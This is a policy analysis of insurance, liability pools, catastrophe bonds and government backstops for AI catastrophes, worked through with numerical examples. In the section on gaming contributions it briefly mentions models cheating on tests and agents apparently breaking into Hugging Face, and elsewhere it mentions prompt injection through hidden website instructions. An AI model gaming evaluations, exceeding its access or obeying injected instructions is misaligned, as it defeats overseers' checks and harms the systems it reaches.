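| Catastrophe bonds | An event the bond defines | Investors | The interest investors demand | Whoever assesses the risk for investors |
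| Federal backstop | A loss too large for private insurers | Private layers, then the government | Possibly a fee the government sets | Licensed verifiers |

### When payment starts

Trout calls the events that would trigger the 2024 scheme "Critical AI Occurrences". A law could define them by the amount of damage, the technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure). Events that could easily have caused a catastrophe would also count. For example, if a model helped someone release a pathogen that spread poorly and harmed only ten people, those ten could claim under strict liability even though their losses were small.

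Somebody would have to decide what could easily have happened, as the US nuclear regulator had to decide whether Three Mile Island was serious enough. A dollar threshold is simpler, but nobody knows the total damage until most claims have arrived, so victims might sue before they know which rules apply.

Under Friedman's scheme, which is modeled on state guaranty funds, rivals would normally pay only after the responsible developer had paid all it could. As in the earlier five-firm example, the developer would still have its own money at stake.

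But Friedman worries about bankrupting a developer that is close to an important safety discovery, or whose staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous firm. The law could instead make rivals start paying once damages reach a fixed amount or a percentage of what the developer can afford, or it could let an official decide when they start.

An earlier trigger would weaken the developer's incentive to take care. If a developer with $10bn in assets pays only the first $4bn, halving a 2% annual risk saves it $0.04bn a year instead of $0.1bn. It would skip a precaution costing $0.05bn that it would otherwise have taken. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay over time. This would restore much of the incentive if the developer survived, but would also make its competitors its creditors.

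### How large the layers would be

Trout and colleagues describe the US nuclear system, in which insurers cover about the first $500m and plant operators then cover about $13bn. Their diagram for AI catastrophes has similar layers, but they label its proportions as illustrative. CSIS misreports the nuclear amounts as their figures for an AI scheme. Trout and colleagues estimate that private markets could cover an AI catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. Governments would have to provide most of the cover for anything much larger.

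In 2025 Trout suggested a law requiring only the few leading developers to insure. Each would need roughly $2bn or more of cover for catastrophes from an insurer with a high credit rating. A developer's own captive insurer wouldn't qualify.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover, at 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year, or $18m to $30m for $300m of cover. Trout expects the market to fail much above $500m, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual. If developers didn't, it could force insurers to cover the risk together through a *joint underwriting association*. The mutual should cost developers less because it would return any surplus to them.

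Trout expects a broader requirement for a smaller amount of cover to do little good. If many developers and deployers had to buy $100m of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would use their own captive insurers.

Even $2bn is small compared with the $100bn accident in the earlier examples. Suppose the policy pays the first $2bn and its premium fully reflects the developer's care. Halving the 2% risk then saves the developer $0.02bn a year in premiums, plus $0.1bn in expected losses from its own $10bn. The total of $0.12bn doesn't justify care that costs $0.3bn. The policy would have to cover more than $20bn for the savings to exceed that cost.

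Trout's 2024 paper discusses a much higher liability cap, about $200bn, and argues that raising it far above that would make developers do less business rather than take more care. But a cap doesn't provide money to compensate victims. A developer with $10bn in assets and $2bn of insurance can pay only $12bn, even if the law lets victims claim $200bn.

Afroze's layers are much smaller. Each sector's pool would pay the first $50m of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450m, and reinsurers would pay above $500m. These amounts suit ordinary failures. Afroze cites SafeRent, which agreed to pay $2.3m to settle a lawsuit over alleged discrimination by its tenant-screening algorithm.

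Sharing losses between sectors works badly if they all rely on the same model. Suppose one flaw costs each of the three pools $400m. Each pays its own first $50m, and the three split the remaining $1,050m equally, at $350m each. Every pool therefore pays $400m, the same as it would have paid alone.

### Money from outside the industry

A developer that issues a catastrophe bond borrows money from investors and pays them interest, while a trust holds the money. The investors get their money back when the bond expires, unless a specified catastrophe occurs first. In that case, they lose some or all of it, and the trust can use what they lose to pay claims.

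Reti and Weil argue that these bonds could push developers towards tougher safety standards, and a government could require one as a condition of a licence. Suppose investors demand 12% interest on a $500m bond from a developer they trust and 15% from one they don't. Earning that trust would save a developer $15m a year. But once a developer has sold a bond at a fixed rate, it won't pay more interest for being careless until it needs to sell another.

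Trout and colleagues doubt that investors could judge the risk on their own, because developers know far more about their models. Someone would still have to do expensive testing and auditing. The bonds are also costly because they tie up money for the full amount of cover, and they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

Holding the money in advance has one advantage over a promise from rivals, because a major AI accident could reduce the value of every developer. If it halved the assets of the four surviving firms in the earlier example, they could contribute $20bn instead of $40bn. The trust would still have its money, provided it hadn't invested it in AI companies.

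Governments can pay even if the whole industry is in trouble. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes public reinsurance for AI, drawing on precedents from energy, agriculture, finance and medicine. CSIS proposes that Congress design a layered backstop now but introduce it in stages, because without data on AI losses, Congress would be setting its size "in the dark".

CSIS therefore wants an incident database first. Companies could report most incidents anonymously and voluntarily, much as pilots report near misses, but the law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

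Waiting until after a disaster to create a government backstop also carries risks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and stopped large construction projects until the US government intervened. Trout and colleagues fear a similar withdrawal after an AI disaster. They propose that the government commit to a backstop beforehand in return for concessions such as better security, more transparency or payments from the industry. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

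A database of ordinary incidents might reveal little about catastrophes. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests copying an exercise from the US terrorism insurance programme. The government describes an imaginary attack, such as one that disables several cloud-computing platforms, and asks insurers to estimate their losses. A similar exercise for AI could show how many policies one failure would affect, but not how likely that failure was.

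China has begun to use public money to expand AI insurance. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines that call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI. The guidelines name three regions for the first trials. CSIS says the aim is to speed up AI adoption, so the trials may produce more evidence about the supply of insurance than about precautions against harm.

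### How members pay and who checks them

Friedman would divide the unpaid part of a loss among the failed developer's rivals according to their riskiness, which a formula could estimate from their computing power, model size and AI revenue. If the developer left $40bn unpaid and its four rivals had risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, they would owe $16bn, $12bn, $8bn and $4bn. If the first rival had reduced its score to 30, it would owe 30/90 of the $40bn, or $13.3bn, saving $2.7bn.

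At a 1% chance of such a loss each year, that saving is worth about $27m a year. But the developer can get it only by using less computing power, building smaller models or earning less. Doubling its spending on testing would change none of these inputs. The formula would discourage risky activity without rewarding care, unless it also included something like an inspection score.

Afroze's pools would reward practices such as bias audits, human oversight and incident response plans. They would publish the formula for these rewards so that members could see how much each practice would save them. This is fairer than keeping the formula secret, though it also encourages members to do little beyond what the formula counts. A pool could suspend a member's cover for poor performance, but it would need to keep paying that member's victims and then recover the money from the member.

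Trout concedes that a mutual would struggle to price each developer's technical risk, since most of the relevant experts work for the developers. Members could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do with their inspection body. The mutual could also refuse to cover a developer that hadn't adopted specific safeguards, such as those against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads.

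Dattani, Trout and Kvist propose that the mutual also review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that courts are a poor substitute because most lawsuits settle without an expert investigating what went wrong.

A mutual might also have an incentive to keep safety standards low. Under fault-based liability, courts often judge a firm against the rest of its industry. If one member adopted a better safety test, courts might expect it of the others, and the mutual would pay more claims. Trout therefore prefers strict liability. The mutual would then pay for an accident regardless of industry practice, so it would gain from any improvement that prevented one.

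CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify developers' safety practices. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that these verifiers lose nothing if their judgment is wrong, whereas a liability insurer has to pay the claims. A developers' mutual would also have money at stake, but the companies it inspects would own it.

Private inspection could also leave governments with less expertise of their own. Trout takes this danger seriously but argues that private inspection and government oversight often support each other. The threat of government action can keep private inspectors strict, as it seems to have done in nuclear power.

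### What victims would get

Trout's 2024 scheme would give victims of a listed catastrophe one company to sue, the developer, without requiring them to prove that it was careless. The developer could still argue that victims had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their losses. If the damage came to $300bn and the cap was $200bn, victims would receive at most two-thirds of their losses unless the state paid more.

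Exclusive liability would simplify claims but could make deployers less careful. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent catastrophes at lower cost than deployers can, especially as models act more independently. The argument is less convincing if a deployer gives an agent access to a power grid and then ignores the developer's warnings. The developer would need a right of recourse against that deployer.

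Friedman's scheme leaves liability to other laws. Rivals pay only if a court finds the first developer liable and that developer can't cover the damages. If victims rarely win such cases, they get little money from the scheme, and rivals have little reason to monitor one another.

Afroze's pools would pay victims directly, without proof of fault, and then seek recourse against members that had broken the rules. The pools could pay standard amounts for harms such as discrimination by a hiring tool. Suppose a fair tool would reject 7,000 of 10,000 older applicants, but a biased one rejects 7,500. The bias made 500 people lose an opportunity, but nobody can tell which ones. If each lost $5,000, their losses total $2.5m, but paying $5,000 to everyone the tool rejected would cost $37.5m. Dividing the $2.5m among all 7,500 would give each person $333, so the victims would recover only a fifteenth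 of their losses.

A catastrophe bond could pay quickly if its trigger were easy to verify, such as a power cut of a certain size. But victims might get nothing if their disaster did not quite meet the trigger.

### Too few members and shared failures

Suppose a developers' mutual has five members, each with a 2% chance per year of a $2bn loss. Claims would average $0.2bn a year. The chance of at least one claim in ten years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and if premiums only matched the average loss, a single claim would use up ten years of them. The mutual could survive by charging each member a $400m retrospective premium, which a developer with $10bn could afford. A $100bn accident would require $20bn from each member, which that developer couldn't pay.

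Trout sees an advantage in having so few customers, because the insurer can study each one closely. Indiana's banks are some evidence for this. But a small mutual would need outside money to cover the largest losses.

Money from outside the mutual would also help if several developers made the same mistake, but it wouldn't prevent the mistake. Inspectors on loan from those developers might miss it too, so a mutual could also hire some who had never worked for a member. Trout and colleagues want insurers to fund research into such shared failures and ways to contain them, such as "circuit-breakers" for an economy full of AI agents.

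### Antitrust and trade secrets

US antitrust law could treat some pool rules as collusion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or divide up a market, but for most other agreements they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. An article in Lawfare calls an agreement among developers to pause work a hard case.

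Sharing information can be risky too. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to a model that finds security flaws. ProMarket warns that these companies could secure their systems before their rivals can, and that courts might see the arrangement as an illegal refusal to deal with outsiders. A pool that kept its safety tools for members would be open to the same criticism.

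Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal but proposes writing an exemption into the law to remove doubt. Afroze also wants legal protection for pools and says shipowners' clubs have long had it.

An antitrust exemption could allow a mutual's members to share incident reports and agree on safety tests, while forbidding them to discuss prices or customers. Release dates are more difficult, because refusing to cover a model until its developer has tested it further may delay the release, which would benefit the developer's rivals. The mutual's staff or a regulator should probably decide whether to withhold cover, so that competitors don't vote on it.

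The same arrangement would help protect trade secrets. Developers could show their methods to the mutual's staff, who would give other members only a score or a general warning. Friedman notes that many of the largest US law firms already insure one another through mutuals, although they compete for clients. However, engineers on loan to the mutual would eventually return to their employers, taking what they had learned with them. At least for its most sensitive inspections, the mutual would have to choose between using members' engineers and protecting members' secrets.

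### Developers that stay outside

Voluntary cooperation already leaves gaps. Another Lawfare article reports that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates work on risk. The Forum has no legal authority and can't make anyone join. Trout and Afroze both propose making membership or insurance compulsory, but a US law may be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no US assets.

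A government can sometimes reach foreign companies through the places where they do business. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers couldn't unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS. A government could similarly forbid cloud companies from hosting an uninsured model, or its own agencies from buying one.

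This would work less well for *open-weight* models, which people can download and run on their own computers, because there is no equivalent of a port between the developer and the user. Friedman's formula might also give such a developer a low score, since it may earn little from a model it gives away. And if a user removes the model's safeguards, it is harder to justify making the original developer pay for all the harm that follows.

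The law could make companies liable when they deploy an uninsured model, which would encourage them to choose insured ones but require an exception to Trout's rule that only developers are liable. The scheme would also have to decide whether to compensate people harmed by models from developers outside it, as the oil-spill fund does for victims of spills from uninsured tankers. Members would then be paying for risks they couldn't inspect, but without this coverage some victims would receive nothing.

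### Entrenchment, caps and subsidies

A premium of $30m a year would hardly affect the largest developers but could ruin a start-up. Trout's 2025 plan would exempt all but the leading firms, and if the law included smaller ones, it could require less cover from those that do less business. Trout also argues that banning captive insurers protects competition, because if the largest developers insured themselves, there might be too few customers to support an insurer for the rest.

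These replies address the cost of insurance but not who controls the mutual. Its members could use safety rules to delay a new competitor or keep it out. A law that made their insurance compulsory would also need to require the mutual to admit any developer that met published standards, and give rejected developers a right of appeal.

The objection that nuclear liability caps are subsidies applies to AI too. In the earlier example of a developer with a 0.02% annual chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, a $200bn cap cuts the developer's expected liability by 0.02% × $9.8 trillion, or almost $2bn a year. As with the nuclear cap, this matters little to a developer that has only $10bn to lose. The cap becomes a real subsidy once a developer can pay more than the cap.

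Weil would make developers pay more by expanding *punitive damages*, which courts award on top of compensation. If an incident did $10m of harm but had a 1% chance of becoming a $100bn catastrophe, a court could add 1% of $100bn, or $1bn, to the compensation. The developer would then pay for near misses while it was still solvent. However, courts would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and in this example an error of one percentage point would change the award by $1bn. Insurers would also find such awards hard to price, which is why some other scholars want to limit them.

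Compulsory insurance might also create a lobby for weaker liability, since insurers pay less when victims win less. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and cites a study that found that insurers had surprisingly little influence on US liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s. This reply is less reassuring for a developers' mutual, because its owners would want lower liability both as developers and as insurers.

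A government backstop can be a subsidy even if it never pays out, since developers might take more risks simply because the government has promised to cover losses. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the US terrorism backstop has caused moral hazard. This risk could apply to the CSIS proposal too, even though CSIS argues that its backstop would cost nothing if private insurance is sufficient.

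The government could charge developers for its backstop. If it covered losses between $50bn and $100bn, and there was a 0.5% chance each year of a loss of $100bn or more, the fee would have to be at least $250m a year to cover expected payments. Five developers sharing it equally would pay $50m each. If the government underestimated the probability, it would set the fee too low and subsidize all five.

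## A layered scheme for AI losses, worked through with numbers

Suppose a law requires the five leading AI developers to join a pool that pays for losses too large for their insurers. All amounts in this example are illustrations rather than estimates, and the results depend on these assumptions:

- Each developer has $45bn it could lose, including $4bn it has already paid into the pool. The pool therefore holds $20bn. Members share its losses equally.
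- A deployer pays the first $5m of a loss, and its insurer pays the next $25m. If the model was at fault, the deployer can recover anything above $30m from the developer. Otherwise the deployer pays that part too.
- An *event clause* applies when one defect or accident causes more than $100m of losses. The parties then add the losses together. Each deployer keeps a tenth of its own loss (at most $5m), the developer pays the next $1bn, its insurers pay the next $0.5bn, and the pool pays up to $20bn.
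- Courts hold the developer liable, its contracts can't reduce what it owes, and everyone pays in full. There is no government backstop.

| Who pays | One agent, $40m | One defect, $5bn, no event clause | Same defect, with event clause | Catastrophe, $200bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | $5m | $5bn | $0.5bn | 0 |
| Deployers' insurers | $25m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer | $10m | 0 | $1bn | $1bn |
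| Developer's insurers | 0 | 0 | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Pool | 0 | 0 | $3bn | $20bn |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | $178.5bn |

### One agent's mistake

In the $40m case, an agent that runs a factory's machines damages a customer's goods. If the model was at fault, the developer pays $10m. If the deployer caused the accident by giving the agent the wrong instructions, the deployer pays $15m in total and the developer pays nothing.

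The developer would also pay nothing for a $25m accident that was entirely the model's fault, because recourse starts only at $30m. The scheme could let the deployer's insurer recover its money too, which would raise the developer's bill for the $40m accident to $35m and give the insurer a reason to investigate the cause. Under the original rule, the insurer has little reason to pay for an investigation because it pays $25m of that loss whatever the cause.

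### One defect, a thousand claims

In the $5bn case, a defect in one model costs 1,000 deployers $5m each. Without an event clause, every claim falls within a deployer's retention, so the developer responsible for all of them pays nothing. With the clause, each deployer pays $0.5m and the developer pays $1bn.

In the earlier example of 900 separate claims, adding them together reduced the developer's bill because the developer's own retention applied to each claim. Here, the retention that applies is the deployer's. Anyone drafting an event clause therefore has to check whose retention applies to know who benefits from it.

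The parties will also argue about how many events there were. Suppose one faulty set of training data made the model give bad medical advice to 500 deployers and bad tax advice to the other 500. If these count as two events of $2.5bn each, the developer pays its $1bn retention twice and its insurers pay $0.5bn twice, so the pool pays $1.5bn instead of $3bn.

Trout and colleagues recall an earlier insurance dispute in which billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts traditionally ask whether losses happened close together in time and place, but that test is little help when thousands of firms use the same model at once. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts specify what connects losses, for example by stating whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

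A clause could also set an end date for the event. If the developer issues a fix and a deployer ignores it for a month, the clause could exclude that deployer's later losses from the event, leaving the deployer to bear them.

The $100m threshold also creates a sudden jump in what the developer owes. Suppose 20 deployers have lost $4.9m each, or $98m in total, and bear all of it. One more claim of $4.9m brings the total to $102.9m, and the developer then owes about $93m. It would be willing to pay the last claimant well over $4.9m not to claim. Charging the developer 90% of only the part above $100m would reduce its share to $2.6m in this example, but deployers would then bear more of every large loss.

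### The catastrophe and the order of payment

In the $200bn case, an agent operated by the developer disables several power grids. No deployer is involved. The developer, its insurers and the pool pay $21.5bn, and the developer still has $40bn.

If the law caps liability at $21.5bn, the developer keeps that $40bn. If liability has no cap, the law can either make the developer use up the $40bn before the pool pays anything, or have the pool pay first and let victims then claim the developer's remaining assets. The cap and the order of payment are therefore separate decisions, though proposals often treat them as one. A smaller catastrophe of $30bn helps to separate their effects.

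| Rule | Loss | Victims receive | Responsible developer loses | Four rivals lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool first, liability capped | $30bn | $21.5bn | $5bn | $16bn |
| Pool first, no cap | $30bn | $30bn | $13.5bn | $16bn |
| Developer's assets first, no cap | $30bn | $30bn | $29.5bn | 0 |
| Pool first, liability capped | $200bn | $21.5bn | $5bn | $16bn |
| Pool first, no cap | $200bn | $61.5bn | $45bn | $16bn |
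| Developer's assets first, no cap | $200bn | $61.5bn | $45bn | $16bn |

(The developer's losses include its fifth of whatever the pool pays. Insurers pay the remaining $0.5bn.)

The cap affects how much victims recover, but the order of payment doesn't, at least on paper. In the $200bn catastrophe, victims recover 11% of their losses with the cap and 31% without it. The order changes what rivals pay by $16bn in the $30bn catastrophe, but makes no difference in the $200bn one, because losses that large use up everyone's money in any order.

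The cap also weakens the developer's incentive to take care more than any other part of the scheme. Suppose the $200bn catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution saves society an expected $100m a year, but it saves the developer only $22.5m without the cap and $2.5m with it. A developer that considers only these losses would pay $10m a year for the precaution without the cap but not with it. It would not pay $50m a year in either case because, like the judgment-proof firms in Shavell's theory, it bears only part of the loss.

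Putting the developer's assets first makes the developer more careful about losses of a few billion dollars as well. It would pay $4bn of the $5bn loss from the defect, and the pool would pay nothing until a loss passed $41.5bn. But rivals would have less reason to watch one another, which might weaken a scheme that relies on peer inspection.

Victims may also find the developer's $40bn hard to collect. If the developer owed suppliers another $60bn, and a bankruptcy court treated all creditors equally, victims would get about $31bn of the $40bn, after a long wait. The pool's money is available at once. This is a good reason to let the pool pay first and then recover from the developer, provided that victims who are still owed money collect from the developer before the pool does.

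If a state backstop paid another $100bn, victims would still be short by $78.5bn with the cap and $38.5bn without it.

### How large a retention?

A $1bn retention has little effect on catastrophes because they are so rare, but it can affect how carefully a developer tests for ordinary defects. Suppose the $5bn defect has a 4% chance of occurring at each developer each year, and extra testing costing $50m a year would halve that chance. The testing would prevent $100m of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs, so it is worthwhile for society.

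The developer pays its $1bn retention and a fifth of the pool's $3bn, which comes to $1.6bn. Halving the risk saves it 2% of that, or $32m, so it skips the testing. With a retention of R (in billions of dollars), the pool pays 4 − R and the developer bears

R + (4 − R)/5

This reaches $2.5bn, enough to make the testing worthwhile, when R is $2.125bn.

A fixed retention suits only firms of similar size. A start-up with $500m couldn't pay a $2bn retention, while one that size might barely affect a developer worth hundreds of billions. The US terrorism insurance programme, which repays insurers part of what they lose in a terrorist attack, adjusts for size. An insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its annual premiums, and the government then covers 80% of the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*. An insurer with $1bn in premiums and $700m in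 losses would pay $200m plus 20% of the remaining $500m, for a total of $300m.

If the AI developer likewise kept 20% of the pool's layer, it would bear $2.08bn of the $5bn loss from the defect. Each extra dollar of harm would cost it 36 cents instead of 20. Its saving from the testing would rise to $41.6m, which is still not quite enough to pay for the testing.

### What contributions depend on

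Members can also reward care through how they split the cost of refilling the pool. On average, each developer costs the pool $140m a year (4% × $3bn for defects plus 0.1% × $20bn for catastrophes), so the five together cost it $700m a year.

Suppose one developer trains very large models and tests them well. It has 40% of the members' computing power, 20% of their revenue and 10% of their tested risk. Another developer trains smaller models carelessly, and has 10% of the computing power, 20% of the revenue and 40% of the tested risk.

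| Basis for contributions | Large, careful developer | Small, careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | $280m | $70m |
| Revenue | $140m | $140m |
| Tested risk | $70m | $280m |

Only the last basis makes the $50m of testing worthwhile. If contributions followed risk perfectly, halving the chance of a defect would save a developer $60m in contributions and $20m in retention payments, so it would do the testing even with the $1bn retention. If the pool divided only 40% of its costs by tested risk and the rest equally, halving the chance would still save the developer about $51m, just over the cost of the testing.

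Firms could game all these measures. If charges were based on computing power, a developer could rent it through a partner, or copy the abilities of a larger model into a smaller one. If charges were based on revenue, a developer could give its model away inside another product, such as a search engine, and earn the money there. Trout and colleagues call company size and revenue crude measures, and want insurers to track actual use of AI and test each system. But a developer could train its model to pass the tests or submit a more cautious version than the one it sells. The model might also cheat, as OpenAI's agents apparently tried to do when they broke into Hugging Face.

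US deposit insurance has a long record of these difficulties. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors of failed banks, charged every bank the same rate for almost 60 years before introducing risk-rated contributions in 1993. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020), a study by agency staff, describes how the FDIC put banks into nine groups based on their capital and their examiners' ratings. Most public comments supported using both measures. Capital gave weak banks a clear target, while examiners could see problems that the accounts didn't show.

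Banks in the riskiest group were 37 times as likely to fail as those in the safest group, but paid only about a third more for deposit insurance. In data from 1985 to 2000, 28.84% of the riskiest banks failed within five years, compared with 0.77% of the safest. The riskiest paid 31 cents a year per $100 of deposits, and the safest paid 23 cents. The FDIC feared that charging weak banks a fair price would make them fail, and it couldn't charge safe banks very little because it needed money to rebuild its fund. An AI pool would face similar pressure if one of its five members was both careless and short of money.

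Congress then weakened the system further by barring the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks once the fund reached its target. More than 95% of banks paid nothing for about ten years. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks had insurance on $262bn of deposits that they had never paid for. In 2006, Congress restored the FDIC's power to charge all banks. An AI pool that stopped charging when it reached $20bn would lose its best means of rewarding care, and later entrants would benefit from a fund that others had filled.

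Banks also responded to price differences unrelated to risk. In 1995 the FDIC ran two funds, and the lowest rate per $100 of deposits was 4 cents in one and 23 cents in the other. A bank that moved $1bn of deposits to the cheaper fund could save $1.9m a year. Congress ended the gap by ordering a one-time charge of about 66 cents per $100 on deposits in the more expensive fund. Developers would be similarly tempted to switch if two countries ran AI pools with different rates.

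Even the base for the charge can be wrong. A later law changed it from deposits to assets less capital, as the FDIC notes. This stopped banks from lowering their bills by borrowing in ways that didn't count as deposits.

When the FDIC revised its prices in 2006, few banks had failed recently. Garnett and colleagues report that it therefore estimated each small bank's chance of being downgraded by examiners within a year. This may be the most useful lesson for AI. An AI pool could similarly predict which developers will fail their next inspection. The pool would still be guessing about catastrophes, and bad inspections are much better tested as a warning sign for banks than for AI developers.

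### Charging the responsible developer afterwards

The US terrorism programme recovers money after an attack by adding a surcharge to insurance policies. If losses are below a set amount ($42.7bn in 2022), the Treasury must collect 140% of what it paid, according to the Congressional Research Service. A $10bn payment would therefore lead to $14bn in surcharges. Recamara (2026), in *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*, puts annual premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance at $314.1bn, so collecting the $14bn in one year would add about 4.5% to premiums. The surcharge protects taxpayers but gives no insurer a reason to be more careful, because it applies to everyone's policies.

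An AI pool's administrators usually know which developer to charge. Suppose the developer must repay half of the pool's $3bn over ten years, at $150m a year. The developer then bears $2.8bn of the loss from the defect instead of $1.6bn, and the testing saves it $56m a year. In the capped catastrophe, the same rule would raise the developer's loss from $5bn to $13bn.

The surcharge works only if the developer stays in business and can't avoid the debt. The developer could sell its models and transfer its staff to a new company that owes nothing. To prevent this, whoever bought the models would have to take on the debt.

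The pool could also have full recourse against a developer that was reckless, for example one that released a model after its own tests had predicted the accident. In the capped scheme, recklessness would remove the cap and expose the remaining $40bn. If the pool then took back its $20bn first, victims of the $200bn catastrophe would receive $41.5bn. If victims were paid first, they would receive $61.5bn and the pool would recover nothing.

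This threat is stronger than it looks because it applies mainly to the conduct the scheme most needs to prevent. But proving recklessness can take many years, as the *Prestige* oil spill showed. The threat could also lead developers to avoid tests that might later become evidence against them, much as Trout and colleagues say companies bury findings after cyberattacks. The rules should therefore treat skipping a required test as seriously as ignoring its result.

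### Inspecting and expelling members

Inspection has to happen before the loss, so it can address catastrophes that surcharges can't. For companies that use AI, Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of audits, with time in between to fix problems. Companies that don't fix them would pay more or lose cover. The technical tests would recur about every three months and the whole audit every year. A pool could inspect developers in the same way, with an extra check before each major release.

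They support active supervision with figures from cyber insurance. The quarter of large insurers with the lowest claims paid out a much smaller share of their premiums than the quarter with the highest, and the gap grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge of ransomware attacks. This is weak evidence that inspection prevents losses. Sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap, and a bad year would widen it even if the insurers differed only in luck. Insurers with few claims may also have picked safer customers.

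Price differences can at least be large. Trout and colleagues report that engineering inspections have changed nuclear insurance premiums by up to about 40%, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

Expulsion is harder to use in a group of five. If the law makes membership compulsory, expelling a developer shuts it down, and the other four must each put in $5bn to keep the pool at $20bn. Members might tolerate a careless developer to avoid this. They might also expel a careful rival to get its customers. The pool could instead refuse to cover a particular model until the developer fixes it. If the pool did expel a member, it would still have to cover the models that member already had in use.

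### Proving that the model caused the harm

In the $40m accident, who pays $10m of the loss depends on whether the model or the deployer was at fault. If deployers can prove the model was at fault in only 40% of the cases where it was, the developer pays an average of $4m for each such accident, so it has less incentive to prevent them.

An investigator would start by running the same inputs through the model without the deployer's software. Trout and colleagues would also have investigators check any extra training, the documents the system looked up, and whether the deployer's instructions put unreasonable pressure on the model. These checks require records, and some evidence may be outside both companies' control. For example, if hidden instructions on a website misled the agent, the page might have changed by the time anyone looks.

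The developer would also have to keep old versions of its model, since a test on the new version proves little about an earlier accident. The scheme could presume that the model was at fault if the developer couldn't produce the version involved, and that the deployer was at fault if it had kept no logs. Each company would then have a financial reason to keep the evidence it controls.

Investigating all 1,000 claims in the $5bn case would cost $200m, at $200,000 each, and might be wasteful. Investigating a random sample of 50 would cost $10m. If 45 of the 50 involved the defect, the pool could estimate that about 90% of all claims did, give or take roughly eight percentage points. It could then pay everyone 90% of the normal amount, or investigate only the claims that looked unusual. Paying everyone 90% would be quicker but would give money to some deployers who had caused their own losses.

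### Who certifies an event

A ruling that the 1,000 claims are one event moves $4.5bn of losses away from deployers, so they will want it, while the developer and the rest of the pool will oppose it. The pool's managers therefore shouldn't decide alone.

CSIS compares the accumulation risk from a widely used model to terrorism. Under the US terrorism insurance programme, much can depend on one official, the Treasury Secretary, who decides whether an attack counts as an act of terrorism after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Treasury Secretary can't delegate the decision, and nobody can challenge it in court, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The Process for Certifying an “Act of Terrorism”* (2015).

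The attack must do damage in the United States (or to certain US ships, aircraft and missions), cause more than $5m of insured losses, and be part of an effort to coerce the public or the government. Damage from an AI agent that disabled a power grid by mistake wouldn't qualify, because nobody was trying to coerce anyone. Even when an attack qualifies, the government pays only if total insured losses for the year reach $200m. The programme limits the combined payments of insurers and the government to $100bn a year, as described in GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020).

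Certification can hurt some policyholders. Many businesses that decline terrorism cover have policies that exclude only certified attacks, so they may lose cover when the Secretary certifies one. An AI event clause could have a similar effect if insurers wrote exclusions for certified AI events only. A business's ordinary policy might then cover an isolated error but not the same error when it affected a thousand firms.

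The process had no deadline when the Treasury studied it in 2015. Insurers and others proposed limits of between 30 and 90 days, often with extensions, partly because state rules can require insurers to decide claims within weeks. The Treasury replied that a rigid deadline might not leave enough time for criminal investigations. Recamara reports that the House's 2026 bill to extend the programme would tighten the deadlines.

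The programme has never paid for a certified attack (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*), so the process is untested under pressure. It expires at the end of 2027, and by late September 2026 both houses of Congress had voted to extend it to 2034. Their bills set different thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

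For AI, a technical panel with no money at stake would probably be a better judge of whether 1,000 failures had one cause. It could issue a provisional ruling within 30 days and a final one after the investigation. The American Insurance Association proposed something similar for terrorism, with a provisional decision in 15 days. Courts could then review whether the panel had followed the rules, but they would not need to repeat its technical work.

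### Paying victims before the argument ends

A provisional ruling would let the pool start paying while the companies still argued over who should bear the cost. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses within days. The pool could likewise pay urgent medical bills and lost wages first, then deduct them from each victim's final award. If the panel later found a deployer at fault, the pool would recover the money from the deployer and its insurer, not from the victims.

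In a catastrophe, generous early payments can be unfair to people who claim later. Under the capped scheme, $21.5bn is available for $200bn of losses, enough to pay about 11% of every claim. If the pool instead pays half of the first $30bn of claims, it spends $15bn and has $6.5bn left for the other $170bn, enough to pay less than 4% of each remaining claim. People whose injuries take years to appear would do worst.

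The pool should therefore base its first payments on a high estimate of the total loss and add to them later. If early estimates ran from $100bn to $300bn, it could safely pay everyone 7% of their losses at first. A family that had lost its home would need more than that, so the state would probably have to provide emergency help even if it had never promised a backstop.
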